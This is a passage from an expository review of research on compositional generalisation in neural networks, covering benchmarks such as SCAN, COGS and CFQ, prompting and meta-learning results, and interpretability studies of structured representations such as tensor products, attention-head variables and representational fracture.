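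Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks, which read a command one word at a time and update a vector after each word. A second network then writes out the actions. They tried 180 configurations, with five training runs for nearly all of them, and withheld commands from training in several ways.

| Test | Commands withheld from training | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random split | A random 20% | 99.8% |
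| Length split | All 3,920 that need 24 to 48 actions | 20.8% |
| "Turn left" | All that combine "turn left" with other words | 90.3% |
| "Jump" | All that combine "jump" with other words | 1.2% |

The random split shows that these networks could recombine familiar pieces. One of them, trained on only 4% of the language, still got about 93% of new commands right. But a random sample leaves few real gaps in the training data, because nearly every piece of a test command also occurs there in very similar contexts.

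In the length split, the training commands needed at most 22 actions. Nearly all the correct answers were on the shortest test sequences. When Lake and Baroni forced the best network to produce the right number of actions, its accuracy rose from 20.8% to 60.2%, so stopping too early explains only part of the failure.

The contrast between "jump" and "turn left" is more revealing. In both tests, the network trained on the command by itself many times. But a left turn also occurs in the answers to other commands, such as "walk left", so the network could learn from them how the action fits into a sequence. The JUMP action occurred only in the answer to "jump" by itself.

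On a scale where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction, the network's vector for "run" scored 0.73 with its nearest neighbour, "look", while its vector for "jump" scored only 0.15 with its nearest neighbour. The network had not grouped "jump" with the other verbs, so what it had learned about "run twice" didn't carry over to "jump twice".

With 8 combined "jump" commands added to the training set, the network got 38.3% of the rest right. With 16 it got 77.8%, and with 32 it got 88.4%. A learner that had the rule "x twice" would not have needed these extra examples. Even the successful "turn left" network carried out "jump right and turn left twice" correctly but failed on "jump right and turn left", the sort of gap that Fodor and Pylyshyn said minds do not have.

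Lake and Baroni also tried a small English-to-French translation task. They added the invented sentence "I am daxy" to the training data 1,000 times, and the network then correctly translated only one of eight simple sentences such as "you are not daxy". It got all eight right with "tired", which it had seen in 80 different constructions.

### Objections and harder tests

The "jump" test may be too demanding, because nothing in the training data shows that "jump" is the same sort of word as "walk". Lake and Baroni conceded that the set-up was perhaps too opaque for a network. In *Jump to better conclusions*, Bastings, Baroni and colleagues (2018) argued that SCAN does not always capture the kind of generalisation it was designed to test. They reversed the task, making the network recover the command from the actions, and found that models which did well in one direction did not necessarily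 do well in the other.

*Rearranging the Familiar* (2018) removed the unfamiliar verb and withheld from training only certain arrangements of well-practised words, such as "jump around right", but the networks still failed to learn the rules. According to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), convolutional networks later did better on SCAN, but their errors followed no pattern, which suggests that they had not fully mastered any of the rules either.

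SCAN covers very little of English grammar, so Kim and Linzen (2020) built COGS, a test in which a network translates English sentences into logical formulas. The training set has 24,155 examples, with 21 kinds of deliberate gap. For example, "hedgehog" appears only as a subject in training ("A hedgehog ate the cake") but as an object in the test ("The baby liked the hedgehog"). Kim and Linzen trained transformers and recurrent networks with about 10 million weights each. The networks got 96–99% of ordinary test sentences right, but averaged only 16–35% on sentences that tested the gaps, where scores also varied considerably between runs that differed only in their random starting point.

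COGS separately tests two abilities that SCAN mixes. In most of its cases, the network must handle a familiar word in a new place in a familiar structure, which *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) describes as learning to fill fixed templates. In three cases, the structure is new. For example, the training data may contain phrases like "the cake on the plate" only as objects, while the test uses one as a subject, or the training data may nest clauses at most two deep, while the test nests them three to twelve deep. Kim and Linzen found that the new structures were harder for networks.

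Some of the failure may come from the answer format, since a network could work out who did what to whom and still be marked wrong for its notation. *ReCOGS* (2023) identified three incidental details of the logical formulas that strongly affect scores and argued that they cast doubt on COGS as a test of meaning.

Another difficulty is that a test may be hard merely because its words are rare. Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019) addressed this in *Measuring Compositional Generalization*. Their dataset, CFQ, has 239,357 questions, mostly about films, which the network translates into database queries. If the training set contains "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?", the test set might contain "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?" The parts occur about equally often in both sets, but the combinations differ as much as possible.

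They measured the difference between the combinations as

D = 1 − Σₖ pₖ^0.1 qₖ^0.9,

where pₖ is combination *k*'s share of the training set and qₖ its share of the test set. A combination that makes up half the test set adds 0.5 to the sum if it is equally common in training, 0.34 if it makes up 1% of the training set, and nothing if it is absent. The measure thus depends mainly on whether the network has met a combination at all. *D* is 0 for a random split of CFQ and about 0.7 for the hardest splits.

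Accuracy fell steeply as *D* rose for all three network designs that Keysers and colleagues tested. *-CFQ* (2020) reports the same relationship for designs made specifically for compositional generalisation.

### Prompting a large model

By 2021, researchers had built several hybrid systems to solve SCAN and trained them on the full training set. *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Schärli and colleagues, 2022) then showed that a large language model, the GPT-3 version code-davinci-002, could solve it with 22 examples in the prompt and no change to its weights. Eight examples showed how to break a command into shorter ones, and 14 showed how to translate short commands into actions.

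*Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models* (2022) works through the command "look around right thrice and walk twice". The model first splits it into "look right", "look around right", "look around right thrice" and "walk twice". It then translates these in order, and each answer is added to the prompt for the next. "Look around right thrice" is easy once the answer for "look around right" is in the prompt. The paper also applies the method to CFQ-style questions.

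On SCAN's length split, Zhou and colleagues got 99.7% accuracy with this method, compared with 16.2% when they used the same translation examples without the splitting step. They reported at least 99% on every other split. The 13 remaining errors on the length split were failures of composition. In one, the model correctly translated "run around right" as a turn and a run repeated four times, but for "thrice" it wrote nine repetitions instead of twelve.

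Memorisation presumably does not explain the result, even though SCAN had been public for over four years, because the model scored only 16.7% with plain examples that did not show how to split the commands. The main qualification is that the model did not have to discover the grammar it reliably applied. People wrote the examples that showed where to cut each command, and they chose the translation examples to cover the meaning of every SCAN word.

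The method was also less reliable on a task that looks simpler, joining the last letters of the words in a list. On lists of twelve words its accuracy was 74.0%, compared with 31.8% for ordinary chain-of-thought prompting. Most errors came from dropping or adding a letter while joining, so breaking a problem into the right steps does not guarantee that each step is done correctly.

### Learning from a stream of languages

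Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, returned to the problem with a small standard transformer of 1.4 million weights. They trained it on 100,000 short episodes, each with its own randomly generated grammar. In each episode, the network received up to 14 worked examples and some new instructions to carry out. Because a word's meaning could change between episodes, storing it in the weights didn't help, and the network had to learn how to work out meanings from the examples it was given. This approach is known as meta-learning.

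The researchers gave one such language to 25 people. "Dax" meant a red circle, "wif" a green one and "lug" a blue one. "Blicket" alternated the colors on either side of it, so "wif blicket dax" was green, red, green. "Kiki" swapped the order of what was on either side, so "wif blicket dax kiki lug" was blue, green, red, green. People answered 80.7% of new instructions correctly. The network answered 82.4% correctly when the researchers sampled from its range of answers. In the most systematic of ten training runs, it answered all of them correctly when it gave its single best answer.

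Lake and Baroni wanted to model human behaviour, so they put human-like mistakes into the training answers at roughly the rate people made them. This makes the near-match between 80.7% and 82.4% less impressive. The perfect score is better evidence that the network could apply the rules.

For SCAN and COGS, they created the stream of tasks by swapping the meanings of words in the existing training data. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers for transformers trained with and without this stream.

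| Test | Ordinary training | Meta-learning |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN, "jump" | 99.27% | 0.22% |
| SCAN, "around right" | 51.13% | 0.04% |
| SCAN, "opposite right" | 100.00% | 0.06% |
| COGS, familiar structures | 6.08% | 0.87% |

The ordinary transformer's 6% error rate on COGS shows that much of the failure seen in 2020 had disappeared without any special method. But it still had a 99% error rate on "jump", the original SCAN failure, even though transformers had by then replaced recurrent networks almost everywhere.

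Even with meta-learning, the network got every answer wrong on SCAN's length split and on the three new sentence structures in COGS, which test longer or more complex cases. Its training for these tests swapped word meanings, which gave it practice with new words but not with new structures. In the experiment with coloured circles, where it had practised on many different grammars, it got 77.8% correct on sequences longer than those in its examples.

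Critics can reply that the researchers put the structure into the training tasks, because a program written by people generated the grammars and every episode rewarded composition. Lake and Baroni accepted much of this. They wrote that the method works when a new language resembles the training languages, but that it will not make a standard network handle kinds of problem that were not in its training. They also thought it implausible that children learn from thousands of grammar exercises.

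Their result still answers part of Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge to explain what would stop a network from having gaps. In this case, training prevents them, because a network with gaps makes errors in episode after episode until its weights change. The finished network contains no symbolic component, so it literally meets the unaided reading, though the designers' grammars shaped it heavily.

The case would be stronger if ordinary text had the same effect. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* reports that large language models also learn to combine new concepts from examples in a prompt, although nobody chose their training tasks for that purpose. This may be because some passages introduce an idea and then use it in a new combination, so a model has to handle such combinations to predict the next word well. It is much less clear why this would be enough than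 why deliberate meta-learning is.

### More data or more variety

*Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* (Redhardt, Akram and Schug, 2025) tests whether plain networks can generalize compositionally without a special curriculum if they are large enough and are trained on enough combinations. The networks are multilayer perceptrons, which are stacks of fully connected layers with no attention.

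Each task combined up to *K* parts from a stock of *M*. A part was a table of weights Θₖ, and the correct answer to an input *x* was

y = Ω · ReLU((Σₖ zₖΘₖ) x),

where zₖ sets the strength of part *k*, ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and Ω is a fixed final layer. In other words, the chosen tables add up to the weights of a small network, and the learner has to predict that network's output from *x* and a description of the task. With 16 parts there are 560 ways to choose three, even before the strengths vary.

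The researchers withheld between 12.5% and 99% of the combinations in their main experiments. The networks generalised better when trained on more tasks, and the number of training tasks needed rose more slowly than the total number of combinations. Given enough data, larger networks also did better, although they had more capacity to memorise. When each task combined up to three of 16 parts, the networks scored between 0.95 and 1.00 on withheld tasks, where 1 is perfect. Scores stayed high when the tasks were described in words, and even when they were described only by examples.

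The coverage of the training data mattered as much as scale. The networks failed when a part never appeared in training, or when one group of parts never appeared together with the others. Scores also fell when some parts were rare. Redhardt and colleagues proved that a compact solution exists, but they did not prove that training must find it.

This is good evidence against the view that a network needs special architecture to recombine parts. It is weaker evidence about structured representations, because the main experiment only added the parts together, with no roles to fill and no nesting.

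*Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2025) tested vision models, varying the amount of data separately from its variety. It found that more variety improved generalisation but more pictures of the same combinations did not. DINO and CLIP, two models trained on large collections of images, did better than chance on new combinations but were far from perfect.

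The 5,000 vision models described in the previous section, trained by Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues, had trouble with combinations unlike any in their training data. Training some of them up to 240 times longer made little difference, and models first trained on a large collection of photographs generally did worse than those trained from scratch. Camposampiero and colleagues improved results much more by giving each attribute, such as shape or colour, its own first layer, so that errors about colour could not alter the part of the network that detected shape. This added only 6–16% more weights but raised average accuracy on new combinations by about 23 percentage points. On CLEVR, a set of computer-drawn scenes, accuracy rose from 24.7% to 54.3%.

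These results are compatible with those of Redhardt and colleagues, whose networks received a description of the parts as input. A vision model has to find shape and colour among the pixels, and the picture sets offered only a few attributes to vary. But the results do show that "more scale" is too vague a prescription, because the training data must also have the right variety. Redhardt and colleagues acknowledged that for real-world data nobody knows exactly which parts must be covered.

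### Small transformers and a language model in 2026

Two recent studies looked at why composition fails. An and Du (2026), in *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model*, trained very small transformers on a language like SCAN. If a network represents "jump twice" compositionally, its vector for the phrase should be predictable from its vectors for the parts. An and Du trained a simple function to make that prediction and called its average squared error the homomorphism error. (A homomorphism is a mapping that preserves the way things combine.)

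The networks were trained on commands with one or two actions and tested on commands with five to twelve. They got roughly 40–60% right, and networks with ten layers did no better than networks with one. Inserting meaningless words into the training commands lowered average accuracy from about 47% to 42% and raised the homomorphism error for words like "twice" from 0.002 to 0.012. Across different levels of this noise, a curve based on the error accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy. Penalising the error during training improved accuracy by a statistically significant amount.

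That last experiment is hard to interpret. An and Du defined the target vector for "jump twice" as the average of the vectors for "jump" and "twice", and in the training version their function received both of those vectors. The function could therefore reach zero error by averaging them, whatever the network had learned. Together, the experiments ran in about half an hour on a laptop chip, and they did not show whether the measure would work for large models.

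In *On the Emergence and Test-Time Use of Structural Information in Large Language Models*, Chen, Miller and colleagues (2026) used a much larger network, Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, and ordinary English sentences. They taught it ten grammatical transformations, such as making a sentence passive or turning it into a question. Some examples applied two in succession, so that "The artist applied the makeup" became "The makeup was applied by the artist" and then "Was the makeup applied by the artist?" They adjusted only about 0.5% of the model's weights, because adjusting all of them worked badly on such a small dataset. They tested the model on pairs of transformations it had never seen together.

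| Exact answers | Without the intermediate sentence | With the intermediate sentence |
|---|---|---|
| One transformation | 96.4% | Not applicable |
| Two, in a familiar pair | 0.0% | 82.7% |
| Two, in a new pair | 0.0% | 4.9% |

Without the intermediate sentence, the model scored zero on both new and familiar pairs, though about 87% of its answers on familiar pairs were close to the right wording. The exact score is therefore weak evidence about composition in particular. The right-hand column is more informative, since the model handled most familiar pairs and almost no new ones when given the first step. A version trained without intermediate sentences did slightly better on new pairs, at 8.5%.

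Chen and colleagues concluded that a model fine-tuned on little data cannot flexibly recombine what it has learned, and warned that larger models might behave differently. Their prompts also named each transformation by an arbitrary letter, so the model had to learn what each letter meant from a few thousand examples and then combine the letters. This tested whether the model could recombine newly taught skills, and a model that failed could still be able to turn a passive sentence into a question when asked in English.

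### From toy languages to large models

A great advantage of small networks as evidence is that the experimenter knows all their training data. A failure on SCAN shows that a particular design and training method do not reliably find a simple rule even when the data contain enough examples of it. Success shows that learning that kind of rule does not require a symbolic component. Researchers can also change one factor at a time, as Redhardt and colleagues did with coverage.

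Unlike a new network, a large language model does not start a task with random weights. Its earlier training on text gives it an inductive bias, and that text included many thousands of verbs that behave alike. The failures of small networks are therefore poor predictors of what large ones will do. Success on a toy language may not transfer to real sentences either, because they contain ambiguity, idioms and exceptions.

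The same earlier training makes the standard test unreliable, because a combination withheld by the experimenter may have occurred somewhere in the model's training text. *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs* (Xu, Wang and Wang, 2026) calls this problem combination leakage. It proposes showing the model every example and asking it to write a program that reproduces them. Whether the program uses a few general rules or lists the examples shows whether the model found the structure.

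The examples paired four-letter strings with grids of 16 cells, and each letter controlled four cells. OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model from January 2025, scored 95.7 out of 100 when each letter controlled one row, and 0.7 when each controlled four cells scattered at random. Its programs were almost free of errors in both cases. For the scattered cells, however, the average program used a table with about 318 entries, when 40 would have been enough and copying out all the examples would have taken 320. The scattered version has the same number of parts and equally simple rules, so the model seems to have relied on familiar layouts to find them.

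### How long the failures lasted

The time from a published failure to a solution depends on how much help counts as fair.

| Failure | First published | Later result | Years | Help provided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, length split | November 2017 | 99.7%, May 2022 | 4.5 | Worked examples of how to split and translate commands |
| SCAN, "jump" | November 2017 | At least 99%, May 2022 | 4.5 | The same worked examples |
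| SCAN, "jump", in a small network | November 2017 | 99.8%, October 2023 | 5.9 | A stream of tasks with swapped word meanings |
| COGS, familiar structures | October 2020 | 99.1%, October 2023 | 3 | The same kind of stream |
| COGS, new structures | October 2020 | 0% with meta-learning, October 2023 | Unsolved by this method after 3 | The same kind of stream |

Hybrid systems built for SCAN appeared sooner, starting in 2020. These intervals are also a biased sample, because researchers design methods specifically to overcome famous failures. A failure without a benchmark might last longer or disappear unnoticed.

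If someone had predicted in November 2017 that neural networks would master SCAN within five years, the 2022 prompting result would have proved the prediction right with six months to spare. A prediction that a small network would do so when trained only on the original SCAN commands would have failed, because in 2023 an ordinary transformer trained that way still got more than 99% of the "jump" commands wrong.

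## Measurements inside trained networks

A network can answer every test question correctly without structured representations, so its answers alone cannot show whether it has learned them. Anyone with the network's weights can also record every number it computes between the question and the answer.

### Reading vectors and changing them

The simpler method is to train a probe. A researcher runs the network on thousands of sentences, saves the vectors from one layer, and trains the probe, a small second model, to predict a property of each sentence from them, such as whether its subject is singular or plural. If the probe is usually right about new sentences, the vectors contain that information.

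Even if a probe can read a property from a network's vectors, the network may not use that property. A flexible probe may also compute the property from cruder information in the vectors. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) add in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* that a probe can sometimes read several different descriptions of the same situation from one set of vectors, in which case it cannot show which one the network relies on.

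Intervening gives stronger evidence than probing because it tests cause and effect, which a probe cannot do. The researcher changes part of the vector partway through the calculation, so that it encodes a plural subject instead of a singular one, and lets the network finish. If the network then writes "are" instead of "is", it was using that part of the vector. In a common version called patching, the new numbers come from the same network's run on a different input. In ablation, the researcher removes a component to see whether performance falls. Interventions can mislead too, because an edited vector may be unlike any the network produces on its own.

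A network trained on the board game Othello is the best-known example of both methods. Players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board and capture lines of their opponent's discs by trapping them between their own. In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer to predict the next move from sequences of legal moves, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. Probes could recover what was on each square, and when the researchers edited the encoded board, the predicted moves changed to fit the new position. Later probes gave different results depending on whether researchers labelled the discs by colour or by whether they belonged to the player about to move.

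*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) describes what others found when they examined how the network updates its board. The network used a large collection of local rules for captures, such as "if A4 was just played and B4 and C4 are occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's", rather than one general rule. Its internal board was still usable, so an encoding can be orderly even if the calculation that produces it is a patchwork.

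### Tensor product representations

The Othello probes tested for facts about each square separately. Testing for binding requires a hypothesis about how one vector could hold several parts and their roles. The most fully developed hypothesis is Smolensky's tensor product representation.

A tensor product representation treats a structure as a set of fillers (the parts), each with a role. Every filler has a vector f and every role has a vector r. Multiplying each number in f by each number in r binds the filler to its role and gives a grid of products, written f ⊗ r. Adding all the grids gives the code for the whole structure.

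This example uses the earlier vectors for "cats", (1, 0, 2), and "dogs", (2, 1, 0), and leaves out the verb to keep it small. The role vector is (1, 1) for the subject and (1, −1) for the object.

| Row of the grid | "Cats" as subject | "Dogs" as object | Code for "cats chase dogs" | Code for "dogs chase cats" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1 | 2, −2 | 3, −1 | 3, 1 |
| 2 | 0, 0 | 1, −1 | 1, −1 | 1, 1 |
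| 3 | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 2, 2 | 2, −2 |

The two sentences now have different codes, although each word kept the same vector in both.

Recovering a part from its role is called unbinding. To find the subject, we need a vector that gives 1 when multiplied with the subject's role vector and 0 when multiplied with the object's. Here that vector is (½, ½), because ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1 and ½ × 1 − ½ × 1 = 0. Multiplying it with each row of the code for "cats chase dogs" gives

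½ × 3 − ½ × 1 = 1, ½ × 1 − ½ × 1 = 0, ½ × 2 + ½ × 2 = 2,

which is (1, 0, 2), the vector for "cats". The same calculation with (½, −½) gives (2, 1, 0), or "dogs". Unbinding is exact as long as no role vector is a weighted sum of the others, so adding a role for the verb would require role vectors with at least three numbers. With more roles than that allows, the recovered vectors are only approximate, but they may still be close enough to identify the right word.

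A trained network has no reason to arrange its numbers in such a tidy grid. The version of the formula that researchers fit to networks is therefore

W(Σᵢ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b,

where *W* is a matrix that stretches and rotates the grid into a vector of the network's own size, and *b* shifts the result. The numbers then look like noise to a person, but the network's next layer can easily undo the change.

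This formula is restrictive enough to be wrong. Suppose that a network encodes lists of letters, with positions counted from the left as roles. Then its vectors must satisfy

code(Q M Z) − code(Q S) + code(V S) = code(V M Z),

because Q in first place and S in second place cancel out. Most ways of assigning vectors to lists would violate equations like this.

### Fitting the formula to networks that handle lists

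*The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) uses a method called DISCOVER to test whether ordinary networks learn codes of this form without being designed to. Smolensky is one of the paper's four authors.

They began with ten recurrent networks trained to reverse lists of letters. In each network, an encoder turned the list into a single vector and a decoder wrote the reversed list from that vector. All ten reversed new lists perfectly, so the vector had to contain both the letters and their order. The researchers chose a set of roles and adjusted the filler vectors, the role vectors, *W* and *b* until the formula's output was as close as possible to the encoder's. They then gave the decoder the formula's output in place of the encoder's vector and counted how often it still wrote the whole reversed list correctly.

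This is more demanding than a probe because the formula has to reproduce everything the decoder needs, while a probe may find structure in only a small part of a vector.

The choice of roles is a hypothesis about what the network keeps track of, and McCoy and colleagues compared five.

| Roles | Role of M in the list Q M Z C | Fit to networks that reverse lists |
|---|---|---|
| Left to right | Second | Poor |
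| Right to left | Third from last | Nearly as good as bidirectional |
| Bidirectional | One letter before it, two after | At least 99.98% correct in all ten networks |
| Neighbours | Between Q and Z | Worse than bidirectional |
| None (a "bag of words") | Present | Very poor |

A network that reverses lists has to start from the end, so it makes sense that positions counted from the right fitted better than positions counted from the left.

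McCoy and colleagues repeated the analysis with four network designs and three tasks: copying a list, reversing it, and taking letters alternately from its two ends. Bidirectional roles gave an average accuracy of 97.3% in the worst of the twelve cases and more than 99% in all the others. The neighbour scheme did worse with 729 roles than the bidirectional scheme did with 21, so the number of adjustable parameters does not explain the result. The researchers also trained networks to sort letters alphabetically, a task in which the original order is irrelevant. The bag of words fitted these networks well, as expected if the method detects structure only when a network has it.

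### Seven language models

A language model keeps a vector for every token at every layer, which makes it harder to say where a whole sentence is encoded. McCoy and colleagues guessed that the full stop at the end would contain a summary. They tested this in seven open models: GPT-2 XL (2019) and versions of Gemma 3, Llama 3.1, Qwen3, OLMo 2, Pythia and GPT-OSS. For each model, they trained a separate network to reconstruct the preceding text from the full stop's vector alone. These networks always reconstructed simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet" correctly. They reproduced most lists of nouns word for word, and typically more than half of a set of more complicated sentences.

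When the formula used the roles of subject, verb and object, replacing the full stop's vector with the formula's output gave perfect results on the simple sentences. On the complicated ones, positions counted from both ends of the sentence fitted much better than grammatical roles. The full stop's vector therefore seems to encode mainly a string of words in order. That is enough to distinguish who helped whom, but it is flat in the way Marcus complained about.

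The reconstructing network was often more accurate with the formula's vectors than with the real ones it was trained on. For complicated sentences at the middle layer of GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, its accuracy was 71% with the real vectors and 96% with the formula's. McCoy and colleagues infer that the real vectors have this structure with some noise, which the formula leaves out.

These results show only that the information is present, since a newly trained network extracted it. The researchers therefore tested GPT-OSS itself on six tasks: arithmetic, syllogisms, predicting the output of short Python programs, and rewriting sentences in the passive, in the present tense or as questions. At all 25 layers, they replaced the vectors of every token in the problem, except for fixed wording, with the formula's output and let the model answer. Analyzing this one model took more than 3,000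 hours of computing on top-end chips.

The scheme that fit best assumed that each token's vector encodes that token and all earlier ones, with roles suited to the task, such as "second letter in the list assigned to x". With these roles, the model's average accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of its normal accuracy on every task. Schemes in which each vector encoded only its own token did worse.

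### Moving an adjective by arithmetic

Because the formula is a sum, a researcher can subtract one filler in its role and add another. If the network's own vectors have the same structure, then

vector(Q M Z) − code(Z in third place) + code(U in third place)

should make the network act as if it had read Q M U. In the small list networks, such edits almost always worked.

McCoy and colleagues' first language example is "the clever doctor helped the lawyer". Subtracting "clever" as the subject's adjective and adding it as the object's adjective should make the network behave as if it had read "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". Their illustrated edits to GPT-OSS instead moved words from object to subject while the model was converting sentences to the present tense. Editing "The economists stopped the polite tourists" made it write about polite economists. These edits worked 98.0% of the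 time for adjectives, 95.8% for relative clauses and 89.2% for prepositional phrases. The relative clauses are the most impressive case because a verb inside the clause sometimes had to change from singular to plural to agree with its new noun.

In arithmetic, the researchers changed the 3 in "−2 + 3 × −4" to an 8, which should change the answer from −14 to −34. Edits of this kind worked 97.8% of the time, and the average over 31 kinds of edit was 90.3%.

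In a follow-up test, editing only the vector of the word in question worked almost as well as the full edit for replacing one word with another, but much less well for moving a word to a new role. GPT-OSS therefore seems to spread information about how words are arranged over many tokens. In a second follow-up test, with passives and tenses, edits that respected grammatical structure usually succeeded, while edits that respected only word order usually failed. For these tasks, at least, the model uses more than the flat string found in the full stop.

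### Pairings withheld from the analysis

A network could pass these tests without any systematic binding. It might have arbitrary, unrelated vectors for "cats as subject" and "cats as object". Fodor and Pylyshyn objected to this multiplication of features. The formula can imitate such a code if it can learn every pairing separately.

McCoy and colleagues therefore hid some pairings from DISCOVER while fitting the formula, for instance by leaving out every list with C in third place. If the network's code for a hidden pairing were arbitrary, it could not be inferred from the other lists. The best strategy would then be to place the familiar letters and guess the order of the rest, which succeeds with probability 1/n! for *n* unfamiliar pairings, or one time in six for three. The formula clearly beat this baseline for all the networks except the transformers that took letters from alternate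 ends and GPT-OSS when doing arithmetic.

The networks were trained on all of these pairings, which were held out only from the analysis. The test therefore shows that the networks' codes are regular, but it doesn't show that the networks can handle a pairing they have never seen.

McCoy and colleagues list other limits of the method. People had to propose the roles. A good fit shows that the formula captures the information the network uses, but the formula may also make distinctions that the network doesn't. Several rival schemes for binding vectors are special cases of the same formula, so the method cannot distinguish between them. The method also does not explain how networks compute these codes, since most have no built-in tensor product. And a short program could solve every task in the study, whereas ordinary language mixes rules with exceptions and shades of meaning.

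Within those limits, this is the best evidence so far for the representational reading. It also satisfies the unaided reading, because nobody gave the networks roles or a binding operation. McCoy and colleagues do not think it confirms the strict view that networks must contain symbol systems, because edits that work 90% of the time suggest to them that networks only come close to being symbol systems.

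### Variables in attention heads

In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) studied how a model processes structure. They tested the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3 on puzzles made of arbitrary words. Some puzzles followed the pattern ABA, so after "lamp fish lamp" and "cup road cup", the correct word to follow "tree king" is "tree". Others followed the pattern ABB. The model got 95% right, even though associations between the words were no help.

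Yang and colleagues found three groups of attention heads that work in sequence. Heads in early layers compare the words within each example and replace a word such as "lamp" with something like the variable A. Heads in middle layers predict which variable comes next. Heads in late layers look up the word that variable currently stands for, much as a computer program looks up the value stored under a name.

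The main evidence comes from patching. "Lamp fish lamp" and "fish lamp lamp" end in the same word, but "lamp" is A in the first and B in the second. When the researchers copied the early heads' output at the last word from one prompt to the other, the model's answer shifted towards the other pattern, which could not happen if these heads encoded only the word. Removing the most important heads of any of the three kinds quickly reduced the probability of the right answer to zero. Removing the least important heads from the same layers did so only when almost all of them were removed.

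The variables were not perfectly abstract, because the heads' output still contained traces of the particular words. Yang and colleagues suggest that this could explain why language models, like people, reason better about some subjects than others. The task was very simple, and they studied only one model.

### Where the variables come from

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained networks from scratch on the same kind of puzzle to find out what makes variables appear. They averaged the vectors at the third word of the example over many ABA prompts, did the same for many ABB prompts, and added the difference between the two averages to the vectors for a new prompt. The "flip rate" is how often this switched the answer to the one the other pattern requires.

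| Training data for a small transformer | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| 200 examples | Near 0% |
| 100,000 examples | 100% |
| 100 different words, two patterns | 5% |
| 100 different words, ten patterns | 95% |
| 500 or more different words, two patterns | Close to 100% |

The networks in the third row answered new puzzles correctly, although the test detected no use of variables. With much longer training, their flip rate rose sharply.

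Li and Webb also removed features of the transformer that might favour symbols, such as the separation of queries, keys and values, but the variables still appeared. They even appeared in a plain multilayer perceptron with no attention, which had a flip rate of 100% in all five runs but took about twice as many training steps to learn the task. This result fits the experiments of Redhardt, Uselis and their colleagues, in which the variety of combinations mattered more than the quantity of data or a special design.

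Li and Webb's transformers developed the first of the three groups of attention heads that Yang and colleagues found in large models, but then applied the pattern differently, by gradually rotating the vectors. Nobody yet knows how the perceptron does it.

### Objects in pictures

In vision, binding includes working out which patches of an image belong to the same thing. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, trained a probe to decide from two patches' vectors whether the patches were part of one object, and its accuracy was over 90%. Removing this information from the vectors made the models worse at later tasks, so the models were apparently using it. Models such as DINO learn from images alone, without object labels.

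### The fractured skull

Kumar and colleagues doubt that good performance implies good representations. They propose that ordinary training tends to split a single concept into disconnected copies, which they call fracture. For example, a network might count bricks with one mechanism and apples with another. They propose that training also tends to tie together things that should vary independently, which they call entanglement.

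Their main experiment uses tiny networks that each draw a single picture. The network receives a pixel's coordinates and outputs its colour, so running it on every pixel produces the image. Each hidden unit's activity can be plotted in the same way to show what that unit contributes. On a website called Picbreeder, people had bred such networks by repeatedly choosing images they liked, and one lineage produced a picture of a skull. Kumar and colleagues took a network of the same shape, gave it random weights, and trained it to draw the same skull by the usual method of gradually adjusting the weights.

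The two networks produce pictures that look identical, but their internal representations differ. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate units control features such as the eyes and mouth. Changing one weight can open the mouth or make the skull wink. The trained network has a patchwork of irregular patterns and shows no symmetry until its final layer. Changing any of its weights distorts the skull in meaningless ways.

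Kumar and colleagues tested the objection that the trained network is orderly when viewed along different axes, as McCoy's *W* would allow. They re-plotted the units along their main directions of variation and changed weights in random directions, and the disorder remained. A more serious objection is that a network trained on one skull gains nothing by learning that skulls are symmetrical, because drawing the two halves separately works just as well. People on Picbreeder may have preferred symmetrical images long before the skull appeared, which would have favored networks that represent symmetry. Kumar and colleagues concede that training on a great many skulls might unify the network's representation, but they also think it might only produce more fracture with fewer errors.

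Kumar and colleagues' evidence about language models is indirect. GPT-3 added up pencils, pens and erasers correctly in all three trials, but failed every time with the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 did not make this mistake. Kumar and colleagues reply that better coverage of the training data could hide the fracture without repairing it. That is possible, but it means that only measurements inside the models can count against the hypothesis, however much the answers improve.

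Two later papers provide some. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) trained transformers on sequences whose correct encoding was known in advance. In one test, an encoding that combined all the hidden factors would have varied in 242 dimensions, while one that kept them separate would have varied in only 10. (Five factors with three states each would give these figures, since 3⁵ − 1 = 242 and 5 × 2 = 10.) The paper concludes that transformers favour the separate encoding. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) accepts the hypothesis of fracture and tries to repair the fracture with an extra training penalty that encourages regular patterns of activity. The paper studies "grokking", in which a network first memorises its examples and only much later learns the general rule. Adding the penalty to a standard method of keeping weights small cut the number of training steps needed to learn the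 rule by more than a factor of ten.

These findings conflict less than the titles suggest. McCoy and colleagues studied networks trained on the same roles with many different fillers, whereas the skull network had a single example of symmetry. Kumar and colleagues expect fracture to be worst where data are sparse.

### Orbits without gravity

Vafa and colleagues look at how a network learns new tasks. They reason that if a network has a model of some world, a little new data about that world should lead it to conclusions that fit the model.

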